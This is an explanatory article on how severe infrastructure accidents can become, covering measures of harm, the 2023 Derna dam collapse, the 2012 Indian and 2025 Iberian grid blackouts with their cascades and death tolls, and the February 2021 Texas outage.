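# How large accidents in infrastructure and finance can become

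## How the harm of an accident is measured and what could limit it

Power grids, dams, industrial plants, financial markets and computer networks each serve very large numbers of people, and when one fails, the harm can spread far beyond where the fault began. Nearly all such failures are small, but a few are very large. The collapse of China's Banqiao dam in 1975 killed tens of thousands of people even by low estimates, and the 2008 financial crisis cost the world economy trillions of dollars. Engineers, economists and insurers study extreme cases to prevent a repeat and to find out whether anything would stop a future accident from being ten or a hundred times worse.

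### Accidents, attacks and natural hazards

An accident is unintended harm from a system's failure, whatever triggered the failure. The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) in Belgium, which keeps the international disaster database EM-DAT, also uses intention to separate accidents from attacks. Under EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts*, technological disasters are unintentional and exclude conflict, violence and terrorism. Intention matters a good deal for judging how likely a large event is, because an attacker looks for the weakest point, picks the worst hour and can try again. It matters less for judging how bad an event could get. A reservoir holds the same water whoever or whatever breaks the dam, so an attack can still show how much harm that kind of failure can do.

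Natural hazards are harder to separate from accidents. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) point out in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that even earthquake damage depends heavily on where and how people build. A technological accident triggered by a natural hazard is called a "natech", and PreventionWeb's *Natech* lists fires, explosions and toxic releases at damaged plants as the typical forms. *Hazard*, an entry in the terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), classes dam failures as technological hazards and says that natural events may trigger such hazards.

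In the 1970s engineers built two embankment dams in the valley above the Libyan city of Derna to control floods. On the night of 10 September 2023 Storm Daniel overwhelmed both, and the water went through the city. In *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster*, Armon, Shmilovitz and Dente (2025) simulated the flood once with the dams breaking and once with no dams in the valley. Compared with the run without dams, the breach raised the peak flow at the valley's mouth about eightfold, to some 12,400 cubic metres a second. It also enlarged the flooded area within the city by 67 percent and multiplied the number of buildings in the path of destructive currents almost twentyfold. The flood that overwhelmed the dams was of a size expected every 30 to 50 years.

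Their comparison suggests a workable rule for mixed cases, which is to count as the accident the harm that the failure added to what the storm would have done anyway. By that rule Derna was mostly an accident, though the answer depends on the comparison one picks. *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster* compares broken dams with no dams. A second modelling study, *How extreme rainfall and failing dams unleashed the Derna flood disaster*, concluded that even structurally sound dams would have given minimal protection against so much runoff, though their collapse made things far worse. The no-dams simulation also assumes the city as it was in 2023, but Armon and colleagues think that the dams had encouraged people to settle in the flood channel. If so, the simulation underestimates the harm from the dams' presence and failure.

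Disaster statistics handle accidents triggered by natural events poorly. EM-DAT's *Disaster Classification System* sorts each disaster by the event that triggered it, with an optional tag for associated hazards. CRED's *Disaster Year In Review 2023* (2024) therefore lists the Derna dam collapse among the storms, and a total of technological disasters alone would omit it. The classification also has no category for blackouts, banking crises or software outages. Because no single dataset covers all large accidents, they have to be compared case by case, with attention to the units used to measure each one's harm.

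### Measures of harm

Deaths are the most natural unit of harm, but death counts are less certain than they look. For Derna, the World Bank and UNESCO's *Breaking Point* (2026) gives more than 4,000 reported dead and more than 10,000 people still unaccounted for in January 2024. CRED lists 12,352 dead, including 8,000 missing. *Assessing flash flood erosion following storm Daniel in Libya* gives 5,898 casualties and 8,000 missing along the whole affected coast. The toll varies by a factor of three depending on how one treats the missing.

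Some deaths are hard to link to the accident that caused them. In a long blackout, a person may die at home because a breathing machine stopped or the flat grew too cold, and the death certificate will give heart or lung failure. Statisticians then estimate excess deaths, which are the number of people who died minus the number who would have died in the same place and season in a normal year. If a city normally has 100 deaths a day in January and has 130 a day during a ten-day outage, there are 300 excess deaths, although doctors cannot identify which deaths the outage caused. Such estimates come late and can change the total considerably. After a Europe-wide study of heat deaths in the summer of 2022, the EM-DAT team had to raise its published figures for that year's heat waves substantially.

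When a failure interrupts a service without killing many people, a useful measure of the harm is the number of people affected multiplied by the hours they went without the service. A million people without power for ten hours and ten million without it for one hour both come to ten million person-hours. The ten-hour outage is usually worse, because the tenth hour does more harm than the first, but the product is a better guide than either number alone.

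A monetary estimate covers more kinds of harm than a death toll, but it also hides more. *Breaking Point* puts the damage and losses from Storm Daniel in Libya at $1.65 billion, while CRED puts the storm's economic losses at $6.2 billion, nearly four times as much. Dollar totals also make disasters in poor places look small, because the houses destroyed there are worth less and the wages lost are lower. Dividing by a year's national output corrects for some of this. The $1.65 billion came to 3.6 percent of Libya's gross domestic product, but would be less than a hundredth of one percent of American output. Neither the death toll nor the repair bill includes the harm of displacement, which affected at least 34,000 people in Derna, according to the World Bank and UNESCO.

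Disasters rank differently by deaths, economic losses and number of people affected. In CRED's figures for 2023, Storm Daniel was the second deadliest disaster in the world, after the earthquake in Türkiye and Syria, which killed 56,683 people. Daniel ranked no higher than fifth by economic losses, behind disasters including Typhoon Doksuri ($25 billion) and a drought in the United States ($14.5 billion). A drought in Indonesia affected the most people, 18.8 million, slightly more than the earthquake's 18 million. The rankings differ even more for accidents in the strict sense. The Banqiao dam failure caused far more immediate deaths than the 2008 financial crisis, but the crisis cost more money.

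### Reach, intensity and duration

Most of these measures are built from the same parts, and a simple product shows how they fit together:

harm = reach × intensity × duration

Reach is the number of people or firms that an accident affects. Intensity is the harm to each of them per hour or per day, and duration is how long the harm lasts. Bostrom and Cirkovic similarly describe the severity of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects) and its intensity (how badly), but they have no separate term for time. A separate term is useful for infrastructure because the total harm often depends on how long repairs take.

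Take an imaginary blackout that cuts off 50 million people and costs each of them $1 an hour in lost work and spoiled goods.

| Power returns after | Cost per person per hour | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $1 | $0.5 billion |
| 30 days | $1 throughout | $36 billion |
| 30 days | $1 for three days, then $3 | $101 billion |

Going from ten hours to thirty days multiplies the duration by 72, but in the last row the harm grows about 200-fold. After three days the backup generators have run out of fuel, the water pumps have stopped and each further hour does more damage. Reach and intensity can both change as an accident unfolds, so a careful estimate is the sum of the harm in each period.

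The formula fits sudden deaths less well. Derna's flood wave passed in hours, but the deaths are permanent. For such an event, it is simpler to multiply the number of people in the water's path by the share who died, and to use duration only for what followed, such as the months survivors spent away from home.

### What holds each factor down

An accident's reach, and sometimes its peak intensity, is physically limited by how much stored energy, toxic material and connected equipment is present and how many people are exposed. The cosmologist Martin Rees gives a simple example in his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A boiler explosion in the early days of steam was horrible, but there was an upper bound to how horrible, since a boiler contains only so much steam and only so many people stand near it. Dams work the same way on a larger scale. UNDRR's *Dam Failure* traces the harm to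 the potential energy of the stored water and to the people living downstream. The number of people can matter more than the stored energy. The mining-waste dam that broke at Brumadinho in Brazil in 2019 released at least 12 million cubic metres and killed more than 250 people. The larger of Derna's dams could hold about 22 million cubic metres, less than twice as much, yet the death toll there was at least fifteen times higher. Mud and water behave differently, and a flood was already pouring into the valley at Derna, but there was also a city in its path. The limit can rise over the years even if the dam doesn't change, because people build houses below it.

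An institutional limit mainly reduces intensity, because people and organisations step in so that those the accident reaches suffer less. For example, a central bank lends to a bank that would otherwise fail, or a city evacuates a valley before the water arrives. Quick action can also reduce an accident's reach by stopping a failure from spreading. But such a limit depends on how well the institution is working when it is needed. The World Bank and UNESCO report that engineers observed abnormal settlement and leakage at the Derna dams during construction and in the early years of operation, so there were decades in which to act. After 2011, according to Armon and colleagues, Libya's political turmoil prevented both central maintenance and proper warning of the people downstream.

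Recovery limits how long the harm lasts. It depends on spare parts, repair crews, fuel, and roads to move them on, and an accident may damage some of these too. *Assessing flash flood erosion following storm Daniel in Libya* reports that the storm destroyed 5 percent of the road network in the area where it came ashore and made half of the network inaccessible. When an accident damages what repairs depend on, repair times from ordinary failures are a poor guide to how long recovery will take.

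Because the factors multiply, one strong limit can be enough to keep the total harm small. A blackout across half a continent can do modest harm if power returns by evening. But relying on a single limit is dangerous, because if it fails, nothing else keeps the harm small.

### Records, modelled worst cases and ceilings

A record is the largest harm of a given kind observed so far. A modelled worst case is the largest event that a calculation allows for, and engineers usually design against it. A ceiling is the level of harm that an accident of that kind cannot exceed. People often treat a record or a design figure as a ceiling, and Derna shows what can go wrong in either case.

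The dams were designed to protect the city against floods up to the size expected once in 1,000 years. In the 1970s, Armon and colleagues recount, such a flood was estimated at 14 million cubic metres, which the larger reservoir could easily have held. A reassessment in 2003 raised the estimate to 67 million, about three times the reservoir's capacity. The 2023 flood brought roughly 39 million, which was nearly impossible under the 1970s estimate but well within what engineers should have expected from the 2003 one, by then twenty years old. Modelled worst cases are as uncertain as the models behind them, and experts still disagree widely about how rare the 2023 flood was. Armon and colleagues estimate that the rainfall was less rare than a once-in-80-years event, while a climate study they discuss estimates that it was a once-in-600-years event, even after allowing for global warming.

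Records can mislead because a long period without a catastrophe may be luck. If an event worse than any so far has a fixed chance p of happening each year, the chance of n years passing without one is (1 − p) raised to the power n. When p is one in 100, the chance of fifty years without such an event is 61 percent. If a flood like the one at Derna in 2023 comes once every 30 to 50 years, the dams there had a 22 to 40 percent chance of getting through their first 45 years without one. Fifty years without an event are weak reassurance about a catastrophe, because they rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only an annual chance above about 6 percent.

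An even simpler argument needs no estimate of p. If conditions stay the same and one year does not influence the next, the worst year in a century is as likely to fall in the second half as in the first. After fifty years of records, therefore, the chance that the next fifty will break the record is one half, whether or not there is a ceiling above it. This argument does not show how far the new record will exceed the old one. Statistical estimates of a ceiling help with that, though less than one might hope. Conditions also seldom stay the same. Grids join up, cities grow into floodplains and more firms come to depend on the same software, so the old record often comes from a smaller system than the one now running.

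A convincing argument that an accident's harm has an upper limit must identify a finite quantity that sets it. For example, a flood cannot drown more people than are in its path, and a chemical plant cannot release more poison than it holds or makes. If nobody can identify such a quantity, a long period without a very large accident is evidence that such accidents are rare, but little evidence that their harm is limited.

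### How large is a global catastrophe?

The usual measure comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic, who count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed, but not if it kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage. They deliberately leave the range in between vague. Baum (2009), in a review of their book, interprets the upper figures as a rough threshold. By CRED's count, the death toll at Derna was near the bottom of this range, at about 1/800 of the upper figure. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of historical catastrophes, which they say is very partial, includes wars, famines, epidemics and persecutions, but no failures of infrastructure or finance.

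The money threshold is easier to reach than the one for deaths, and it has become easier since 2008, as $10 trillion has gone from around a sixth of a year's world output to a little under a tenth. In the imaginary blackout above, if each person lost a steady $1 an hour, 50 million people would have to go without power for about 23 years to lose that much. If the failure reached eight billion people, they would lose it in 52 days.

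An accident that reached the yardstick of ten million deaths would kill about one in 800 people now alive, so it would have to be some 800 times deadlier to cause human extinction. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or a drastic and permanent loss in the quality of life, as a small and especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. In the formula, an existential catastrophe must have a reach that includes everyone or a duration that never ends. A failed grid or bank does not come close to either while people outside the affected area can send help or survivors inside it can rebuild.

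## Continental blackouts: India in 2012 and Iberia in 2025

Blackouts affect more people at once than most other accidents, but they have usually been short. On 31 July 2012 power failed across northern and eastern India, where about half the country's people live, and operators restored most of it within eight hours. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power within about 90 seconds and had nearly all of it back by the next morning. How bad a blackout could get depends on what kept these two from spreading further and why power returned so soon.

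### How a cascade works

A power grid stores almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. All the large generators in a synchronous area turn in step, at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in India and Europe. When consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. The opposite happens when generation exceeds consumption. The frequency is nearly the same throughout the area, but the voltage can be too high in one province and too low in another.

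Relays protect lines, transformers and generators from damage. A relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading leaves a set range, which is called tripping the line or generator. The power that a tripped line was carrying shifts to the remaining paths. Suppose three parallel lines carry 400 megawatts (MW) each and can safely carry 500. If one trips, the other two have to carry 600 each. If a second trips, the last has to carry 1,200, and it trips too. The region at the far end has then lost 1,200 MW of imports because of a fault on one line. Operators try to prevent this by following the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. The three lines would meet it only if they carried no more than 333 MW each.

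Losing lines can also throw generators out of step. India's Enquiry Committee (2012), which investigated the July blackouts, compares generators joined by power lines to weights joined by springs. The generators swing and settle after a small disturbance, but a large one, such as the loss of a critical line, can push them so far apart that nothing pulls them back. The power on the lines between them then swings violently, relays open those lines, and the grid splits. In the part that is short of power, the frequency falls and automatic equipment cuts off some customers to save the rest (load shedding). If it cuts off too few, generators disconnect to avoid damage, the shortage grows, and that whole part of the grid goes dark.

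### India, 30 and 31 July 2012

In 2012, India's Northern, Western, Eastern and North-Eastern grids ran in synchrony. The fifth regional grid, the Southern, exchanged power with them only over direct-current links. In the early hours of 30 July, the North was consuming about 5,700 MW more than it generated, and the West had a surplus of about 6,200 MW. The connection between them was weak because the grid company had taken one circuit of the main route, through Bina, Gwalior and Agra, out of service for an upgrade, and insulator problems had disabled other links. Of the 48 high-voltage lines the committee listed as out of service that night, operators had switched off more than half to keep the voltage from rising too high. These outages left a single main circuit between the two regions.

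The circuit was carrying about 1,450 MW between Bina and Gwalior, though its conductors could carry much more without overheating. The flow was twice the line's natural load of 691 MW, the level at which a line neither raises nor lowers the voltage. Regional controllers had told utilities in the North to cut consumption and those in the West to cut generation, with almost no effect. The committee partly blamed the pricing, because a utility paid very little for taking more power than it had scheduled when the frequency was close to 50 hertz. The maximum fines for disobeying instructions were also tiny compared with the damage disobedience could do, and some utilities had reportedly not paid them.

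At 02:33 the line tripped, although there was no fault on it. A relay of the type fitted there divides the voltage by the current, because a short circuit produces a high current at a low voltage and so gives a low ratio. But a heavy load at low voltage also gives a low ratio. For a line with voltage V carrying power S, the ratio (the impedance) is roughly

Z = V² / S

At 400 kilovolts (kV) and the line's natural load, the relay would measure about 230 ohms. On 30 July, at 374 kV and 1,450 MW, it measured about 96. The committee concluded that the reading had probably fallen within the relay's backup setting, which is meant for distant faults.

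Less than four seconds later the North was cut off from the other regions. Power from the West had been reaching it by a long detour through the East, and the northern generators had begun to slow down relative to all the others. Relays then opened the lines between East and North, and the North lost about 5,800 MW of imports. Its automatic equipment was designed to shed some 4,000 MW of load if the frequency fell too low and another 6,000 MW if it fell too fast. Together these would have covered the loss, but the equipment shed far less than designed. Parts of the North began to lose power about 15 seconds after the split, and nearly all the rest soon followed. The other three regions now had 5,800 MW too much. Their frequency rose to nearly 51 hertz and several power stations tripped, after which the remaining system stabilized.

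Operators had restored the North by 16:00. Twenty-one hours later, with many of the same lines still out of service, the line that had tripped the day before tripped again in the same way. It was carrying less power this time, but the voltage was also lower, and the formula gives about 105 ohms. The grid now split inside the Eastern region, close to its border with the West, so most of the East and the whole North-East stayed connected to the North and shared its shortage. The frequency there held at about 48.1 hertz for roughly a minute. The committee thinks the system might have recovered then if power stations had switched on the governors that automatically raise output when the frequency falls. Indian rules had required this for years, but many stations had not complied. More equipment then tripped, and all three regions lost power.

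The Northern grid was carrying about 36,000 MW of load when it failed on the first day. On the second day, after the same initial fault, the blackout cut off about 48,000 MW, a third more, so the first blackout was a poor guide to how far the second would spread.

### How many people lost power in India?

The usual figure for the number of people affected on the second day is 620 million, about half of India's population at the time. The Enquiry Committee gives the loss in megawatts and lists the affected places, which come to 19 states plus Delhi and Chandigarh. The 620 million appears to be a count of residents rather than of people who lost power. According to one widely repeated breakdown, only about 320 million of them had electricity. The other 300 million may have suffered from stopped trains and water pumps, but they had no supply at home. A count of residents also includes people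 whose power stayed on, such as customers of the Calcutta Electric Supply Company, whose network kept running in isolation from the grid.

The load figures are consistent with this. India lost 48,000 MW in 2012 with 620 million people affected, or about 77 watts each, roughly the power of one incandescent light bulb. Spain and Portugal together lost about 31,500 MW in 2025 with some 50 million people affected, or around 630 watts each. By load, the Indian blackout was only one and a half times as large as the Iberian one.

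If reach means the number of people who lost service, 320 million is the better figure, though it is also an estimate. It would still be a record. The previous largest blackout, in northern India in 2001, affected 230 million people, though that count may have the same flaw. The committee reports that most of the supply was back after about five hours in the North, eight in the East and two in the North-East. That puts the harm on 31 July at very roughly 2 billion person-hours without power, compared with half a billion in Iberia.

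### Iberia, 28 April 2025

The Iberian grid failed because its voltage was too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of Europe's transmission operators on its investigation, calls the blackout the first of its kind and Europe's most severe in over 20 years.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between lines and equipment in each cycle without doing any work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, and the voltage rises unless generators or coils called shunt reactors absorb it. That day, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the grid had two periods of oscillation, at 12:03 and 12:19. Operators in Spain and France damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Spanish operators had disconnected some reactors while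 the voltage was low during the oscillations. By 12:32 only about 58 percent of the country's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand.

Then the voltage began to climb. Large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so their absorption also fell and the voltage rose further. Each time high voltage tripped a generator, the grid lost the reactive power absorption that generator had provided. The sequence below takes the moment of total blackout from the trade publication Digital Substation and the other times from ENTSO-E and Power Magazine.

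| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
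| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

The three large trips add up to about 2,000 MW. Another 525 MW or so was lost from small plants, many on rooftops, that operators could not see or control. Together, these losses were only about 8 percent of the load Iberia was about to lose, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

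Automatic load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. It can worsen an overvoltage, because the customers it disconnects had been absorbing reactive power. The panel's simulations suggest that more heavy rotating generators would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe, but that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have stopped the cascade.

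The blackout set off an argument about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, as Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews. The panel's findings support neither side entirely. Renewable plants made the voltage swings larger, but they were following Spanish rules. Several large conventional power stations provided the reactive power expected of them less than 75 percent of the time, at no financial cost. Spain also allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, against 420 kV elsewhere in Europe, although some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage. Other generators tripped earlier than the rules permitted. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, adds that a generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. The Spanish operator replaced it overnight but decided in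 the morning that the unit did not need replacing for the rest of the day.

According to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning had shown that the system was N-1 secure, meaning it could withstand the loss of any one component. But a single rise in voltage pushed many generators past their limits at nearly the same time.

### Why the blackouts stopped where they did

The edge of a synchronous area is the strongest barrier to a cascade. A direct-current link between two areas converts alternating current to direct current and back, and operators set how much power it carries. The generators on either side don't have to run in step, so a falling frequency in one area cannot pull down the frequency in the other. If one area collapses, the other loses a known amount of power, which it can prepare for. Direct-current links protected southern India in 2012. The South lost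 about 2,000 MW of imports when the East collapsed, and its frequency fell from 50.06 to 48.88 hertz. Load shedding cut demand by 984 MW, a second link automatically raised its supply from the West from 880 to 1,100 MW, and the Southern grid survived.

A direct-current link doesn't necessarily help the side that is failing. Spain's direct-current link to France had a fixed setting, and it kept exporting power for three seconds after the other lines between the two countries had tripped.

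Containing a blackout within a synchronous area depends on relays splitting the grid in time. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* credits the prompt automatic disconnection at the French border with sparing the rest of Europe. Only a small area of southern France briefly lost power. Iberia had also been cut off from the continent for about an hour on 24 July 2021. Some customers lost power then, but the system suffered no major damage, according to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe*. Separation protected the rest of Europe both times, but Iberia's own grid survived only in 2021, when it could keep its voltage and frequency under control.

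The edge of a synchronous area physically limits how far a single cascade can spread. A split inside the area is a much less dependable limit, because it happens wherever generators lose synchronism and relays respond, and in India that place changed from one day to the next. The edges also change, though more slowly. India synchronised its Southern grid with the other four at the end of 2013, so the boundary that protected the South no longer exists. The continental European area took in Ukraine and Moldova in 2022 and the Baltic states in 2025. Larger areas have more reserves to share and absorb small failures better, but they also make larger cascades possible. The edge gives no protection if the same cause, such as a faulty software update, disables equipment in several areas at once.

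### Why the power came back within hours

A large power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any, so most stations cannot restart by themselves on a dead grid. Operators can bring power in from a neighbouring grid that is still running, or they can use black start, which begins with stations that need no outside supply, often hydroelectric ones. They energise a line from such a station to a larger one, connect just enough customers to keep generation and consumption in balance, and repeat this until they have a small working grid, called an island. They then bring neighbouring islands to the same frequency and join them. An island with only a few generators can collapse if too much demand or uncontrolled solar power comes on at once.

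Spain began restoring power with help from France and Morocco and later added black starts, in which power stations restart without electricity from the grid. Portugal used black starts at two power stations first and later got help from Spain. Power Peak Digest reports that eight islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, were running in Spain by 15:30. But several attempts failed, including those in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring ones. Power Magazine reports that some black-start units did not start and that some voice links to power stations and local network companies failed during the outage.

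Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia had power again at around 17:00. *Blackout in Spain*, a paper on the emergency medical services, reports that 55 percent of Spain's supply was back at 22:55. Portugal restored its transmission grid at 00:22 the next day, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain restored its own at about 04:00, after more than 15 hours. The usual figures of 12 and 16 hours come from these times, but individual customers' outages could be shorter or longer. Demand did not recover completely until 11:00 that morning.

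India restarted in much the same way. The *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* says that on 30 July, hydroelectric stations in the north started without outside power, and the intact Eastern and Western grids supplied start-up power to the coal stations. The Enquiry Committee complained, however, that some units took too long to start after receiving power.

A restart this quick is possible because most of the equipment is still intact. Relays disconnect lines and generators before high currents and voltages can destroy them. These disconnections also spread the cascade in both blackouts, so protection can make a blackout larger but also shorter. Setting relays to tolerate more stress would stop some cascades but damage more equipment, and a blackout that destroys large transformers can last far longer than a day.

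### How many people died?

Officials reported eight deaths from the Iberian blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Half were due to fires or to carbon monoxide from equipment such as generators and heaters. Researchers have also searched mortality statistics for deaths that are harder to identify.

The most thorough estimate of deaths from the Iberian blackout is by Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. They trained statistical models on daily deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024, allowing for temperature, season, holidays and the pandemic, and used them to predict how many people would have died in the last days of April 2025 without a blackout. In Spain, 167 more people died than predicted on the day of the blackout and the two days after it (95 percent interval: 28 to 300). More than half of the excess was among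 women aged 85 or over. They found no clear excess in Portugal.

García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier used Spain's routine monitoring system and found 147 excess deaths over the same three days. Their interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, which includes zero. When they compared the result with other spring days in 2025 and five earlier years, it ranked twelfth out of 162, so an excess as large turns up by chance about one time in fourteen. The two studies also differ on who was most at risk. García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84.

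Over the whole week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate for Spain falls to 72 deaths, with an interval extending well below and well above zero. The estimate may fall because the blackout brought forward by a few days the deaths of people who were already very frail. It may also fall because the longer period adds days on which the blackout had little effect, so ordinary variation hides a real increase. The first explanation implies much less lost life than the second, and the data do not distinguish between them.

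The evidence from North America is stronger on this point. On 14 August 2003 a cascading failure cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario, and New York City was without power for up to two days. Anderson and Bell used a regression model to estimate how far mortality in the city departed from its normal level on those days. Deaths from accidents rose by 122 percent and other deaths by 25 percent. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, which summarises the study, gives the total as about 90 excess deaths, an increase of 28 percent. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable.

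The suggested causes are mostly disruptions to everyday services. Lifts and the subway stopped, so people had to climb stairs and walk long distances. Ambulances took longer to arrive, and pharmacies closed. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* mentions 800 rescues from lifts and notes that the evening temperature was moderate, so heat was probably not the main cause.

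Anderson and Bell also found that the risk of death stayed elevated for the rest of the month, which suggests that the blackout did more than bring deaths forward by a few days. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found a similar pattern among nursing-home residents in Florida after Hurricane Irma. The odds of dying were 24 percent higher within seven days in homes that lost power than in those that kept it, and still 12 percent higher after thirty days.

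New York's 28 percent increase is much larger than Spain's, which García-García and colleagues put at about 4 percent. The New York outage lasted longer, but the estimate for it also rests on very few days in one city. Konstantinoudis and Riou warn that studies of this design have little statistical power and assume that the blackout caused the extra deaths. Smaller outages in New York between 2002 and 2014 were associated with increases of only 2 to 6 percent over the following days. The evidence probably can't narrow the increase in the first days of a big-city blackout beyond a range from a few percent to around a quarter.

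### If a whole synchronous area went dark

The continental European synchronous area serves roughly 400 million people, and the eastern North American one serves more than 200 million. No cascade has yet blacked out all of either area. The 2003 blackout left most of eastern North America with power.

A total collapse should be unusual because when a grid splits, one side is typically short of power and the other has a surplus. The side with the surplus is easier to stabilize, since it only needs some of its generators to reduce output or trip. The western side of India's grid survived this way twice. For everything to go dark, the protection would have to fail on both sides, or the grid would have to break into many pieces, each with its own shortage. A voltage cascade, however, can spread without a shortage, as long as it meets generators close to their voltage limits. The panel found causes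 much like those in Spain behind a 2024 disturbance in southeastern Europe, so the weakness is not unique to Spain. A cascade that began in the middle of Europe would also have more routes to spread than one in Spain, which lies at the end of the continent behind a few lines that relays can open.

If all 400 million people in continental Europe lost power for ten hours, they would spend about 4 billion person-hours without electricity, eight times the total for the Iberian blackout. There were about 3.4 excess deaths per million inhabitants in Spain in 2025 and about 11 per million in New York in 2003. At those rates, a continental blackout would kill roughly 1,400 to 4,500 people. The toll could be higher in January, since neither blackout happened in freezing weather, but even 4,500 deaths is about 1/2,000 of the 10 million that Bostrom and Cirkovic use as a yardstick for a global catastrophe.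 At the earlier illustrative cost of $1 per person per hour, a full day without power would cost just under $10 billion, about a thousandth of their threshold for damage.

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that power would return as quickly as it did in Spain. Spain restarted with power from France and Morocco, and the regions where black start failed drew power from neighbouring regions. If the whole area collapsed, France would be dark too. Help could come only from outside the area, over direct-current links, not all of which can energise a dead grid. Otherwise, each country would depend on its own black-start stations, some of which did not start in 2025. A wider blackout can therefore last longer, in which case multiplying the Iberian figures by eight would give too low a total.

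Nobody has restarted a grid of that size from nothing, so any estimate of the time needed is a guess. Days seem more likely than weeks, because the equipment would probably be intact and many islands could form in parallel. But the crews would need working telephones and control links throughout. The expert panel recommends that grid operators and key power stations have at least 24 hours of communications that work without public networks or outside power. A three-day restart would need them for longer than that minimum.

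## Blackouts that last for weeks or months

Hurricane Maria cut off power to nearly all of Puerto Rico's 3.3 million people in September 2017, and many of them went without it for months. The Iberian blackout cut off more than fifteen times as many people, but only for roughly ten hours. The most widely used estimate of excess deaths in Puerto Rico is 2,975, compared with 167 in Spain. The hurricane itself explains part of the difference, but much of it comes from how long the power was out. People can manage for a while on what they have stored, but a blackout becomes more dangerous as those stores run out.

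### What fails first and what fails later

Lifts, trains, traffic lights and card terminals stop at once unless they have a battery. Mobile phone masts usually have batteries, but these often last only a few hours. Shops that still have food can sell it only for cash, and cash machines don't work. Petrol stations can't pump the fuel in their underground tanks. The US Department of Agriculture advises people to throw out perishable food after four hours in a fridge without power. Food in a full freezer keeps for about two days.

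Water usually lasts longer, because water towers and hilltop reservoirs keep up the pressure after the pumps stop. Once the pressure drops, dirty water can seep into the pipes. The authorities then tell people to boil their water, which is hard for those with electric stoves during a blackout.

Medical care fails in stages. A home oxygen machine stops when the power goes out, leaving the patient with a battery or a few cylinders. Dialysis patients usually need treatment three times a week, so a clinic closure of several days endangers them. Hospitals have diesel generators, and American hospitals plan for 96 hours without outside support. After that they need fuel deliveries, which depend on working pumps, telephones and roads. By the end of the first week, medical care depends largely on whether help can arrive from somewhere that still has electricity.

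### Texas, February 2021

In mid-February 2021 an Arctic front brought temperatures as low as −14 °C to Austin. It froze power stations and the gas wells that supplied many of them. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by the US energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids (NERC), traced 44 percent of the generating failures in Texas and nearby states to freezing and another 31 percent to fuel problems, mostly with gas. In four out of five freezing failures, the temperature was above the minimum that the unit was supposedly designed to withstand. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, lacked an average of 34,000 MW of generation for over two days, equal to nearly half of its highest recorded winter demand.

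In the early hours of 15 February the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, against a normal 60. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. Operators cut off enough customers to bring the frequency back up with four minutes and 37 seconds to spare. In a written answer to a member of Congress, ERCOT (2021) agreed that the whole system could have lost power if operators had not cut so much demand.

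Operators kept cutting demand for nearly three days, by up to 20,000 MW. They meant to rotate the outages so that nobody would lose power for long, but some people had none for as long as four days. The cuts also reached gas facilities, so the power stations lost more of their fuel.

Texas could import little power from its neighbours. The direct-current links that protect its grid from cascading failures elsewhere could bring in only slightly more than 1,000 MW. MISO, a grid operator whose southern area faced the same cold, imported nearly 13,000 MW from the east at the peak. At their worst points, MISO and another neighbouring operator together had to cut only 3,418 MW of demand.

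The state's final count of deaths from the storm is 246 (Svitek, 2022). Insurance Journal (2022) lists the causes. Hypothermia killed 161 people, 125 of them aged 60 or over. Another 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for example when they lost dialysis or oxygen treatment. Carbon monoxide killed 19 and fires killed 10. Road accidents killed 22, probably more because of ice than because of the blackout.

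The count is probably much too low, because Texas DSHS (2021), the state health department, included a death only if a medical certifier confirmed the link to the storm. BuzzFeed News (2021) instead compared weekly deaths, excluding those from Covid-19, with a baseline from 2015 to 2019. It estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February alone, with a range of 426 to 978.

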